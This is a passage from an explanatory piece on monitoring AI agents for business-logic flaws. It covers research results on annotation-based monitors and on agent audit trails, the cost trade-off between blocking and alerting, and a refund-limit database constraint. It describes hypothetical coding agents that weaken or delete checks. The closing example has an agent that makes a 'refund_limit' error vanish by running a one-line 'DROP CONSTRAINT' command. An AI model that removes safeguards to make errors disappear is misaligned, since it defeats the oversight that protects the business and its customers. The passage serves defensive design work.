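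One of the researchers annotated 47 real applications, knowing only the type of flaw in each, and Anota found 43 of the flaws. The researchers then turned to 60 popular projects, skipping any they couldn't understand within an hour. They found 22 new flaws and had two false alarms. Writing the annotations took about an hour per project, and the monitor slowed programs by 5% to 10%.

These results are weaker evidence about refund limits than the term "business logic" suggests. Wang and colleagues use the term for any flaw that depends on what the program is meant to do, including passwords in log files and uploads of dangerous files. None of the 22 new flaws concerned an amount, and only one was classed as a permission problem. Anota missed four flaws, including one in Apache Superset, a data-analysis program whose permission system the researcher didn't understand well enough to annotate.

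In a separate study, 11 people new to Anota annotated six unfamiliar applications, and their annotations exposed the known flaw in 55 of 66 attempts. Seven of the 11 failures involved a single missing access check. The researchers concede that Anota isn't ideal for such flaws, because a developer who knows that a page needs protection can simply add the check.

That objection applies to omitted checks, but not to weakened ones. If a check already exists, an annotation is a second copy of its rule. An agent that adds an exception to the check leaves the annotation in place, so the next excessive refund triggers it. But the agent could delete the annotation as easily as the check, so this works only if the company blocks or reviews changes to annotations.

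### A record of who acted

Permission rules are hard to monitor from stored data alone. In AgenTest, the customer-service study by Quan and colleagues, about 60% of the faulty runs were undetectable from the final data. Most of these runs hadn't changed the data at all, and the rest left it as it might have been after a permitted action.

After the agent added Alice's extra bag to Bob's reservation, the database held a valid reservation and a valid charge, just as it would if Bob had asked for the bag. A constraint on the reservation table therefore can't catch the change unless the table also records who made the request.

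The shop has the same problem with its rule that refunds above 500 euros need a manager. A row with a refund of 800 euros doesn't show whether a manager approved it. The shop could add a column for the approver and require an entry:

```sql
CHECK (value <= 500 OR approved_by IS NOT NULL)
```

It should also require the entry to refer to a real manager. Even then, a program could fill in a manager's name without asking anyone. A record of the manager's own login, kept by a separate approval service, would be stronger evidence.

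Database constraints can't catch violations that change no stored data. If a customer reads a stranger's invoice, for example, the monitor has to inspect the request and the response. Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins used monitors to judge whether AI agents had exploited a business-logic flaw. Some compared the data before and after an attempt, some checked responses for protected content, and others recorded outside effects, such as a message to another system. For the flaw in Graylog that let users create access tokens for other people, the monitor identified the caller and the new token's owner, and reported a violation only if they differed and the token was real. The researchers then checked that it reported the known attack and did not report a violation when a user created a token legitimately.

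Many such rules don't require AI judgement while the system is running. In AgenTest's basic tests, 85% of the checks were fixed rules about actions and data, such as who owned a record or in what order things happened. Quan and colleagues suggest enforcing these rules in the tools that the agents use. A language model had to judge the remaining checks, which concerned conversation, such as whether a customer had really agreed. Human reviewers confirmed 161 of the 195 violations that the whole system reported on one model, so about one report in six was wrong. At that rate, letting the system cancel refunds by itself would be risky.

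### Blocking or alerting

Whether a monitor should block an action or only raise an alarm depends on how often it is right and what its mistakes cost. Let q be the share of flagged refunds that really are wrongful, L the loss from paying a wrongful refund, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. If the shop can't recover money once it has paid, blocking is cheaper than alerting when

q × L > (1 − q) × C.

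If a wrongful refund costs 50 dollars and refusing an honest customer costs 10, the shop should block when more than one flag in six is correct. If a wrongful refund costs 5,000 dollars, blocking makes sense even when only one flag in 500 is correct. The shop could also hold a flagged refund until a person reviews it, which delays honest customers but keeps the money in the account.

This favours blocking for a firm rule like the refund limit and alerting for a guess like "this refund is unusually large". A company can estimate q before it switches a rule on by applying the rule to past transactions and examining each refusal, as Bobadilla and colleagues did. It can then run the rule for a few weeks with alarms only. Every alarm means that either the rule is wrong or the company made a payment it should not have made.

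The rule has to allow for legitimate exceptions. If the shop decides to reimburse return shipping, a refund of 108 euros on a 100-euro order becomes correct, but the constraint still rejects it. The shop could store the approved shipping cost with each order and change the condition to `refunded <= paid + return_shipping`. Refunds would still be limited, and someone with the right authority would decide how large the exception is.

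If nobody updates the rule, the refusals turn into tickets. A support worker reports that a refund fails with the error `refund_limit`, and a developer passes the ticket to a coding agent. An agent with permission to change the database's structure can make the error disappear with one line:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders DROP CONSTRAINT refund_limit;
```

The constraint therefore needs the same protection as a written specification, which here means giving the agent a database login that can't alter it.
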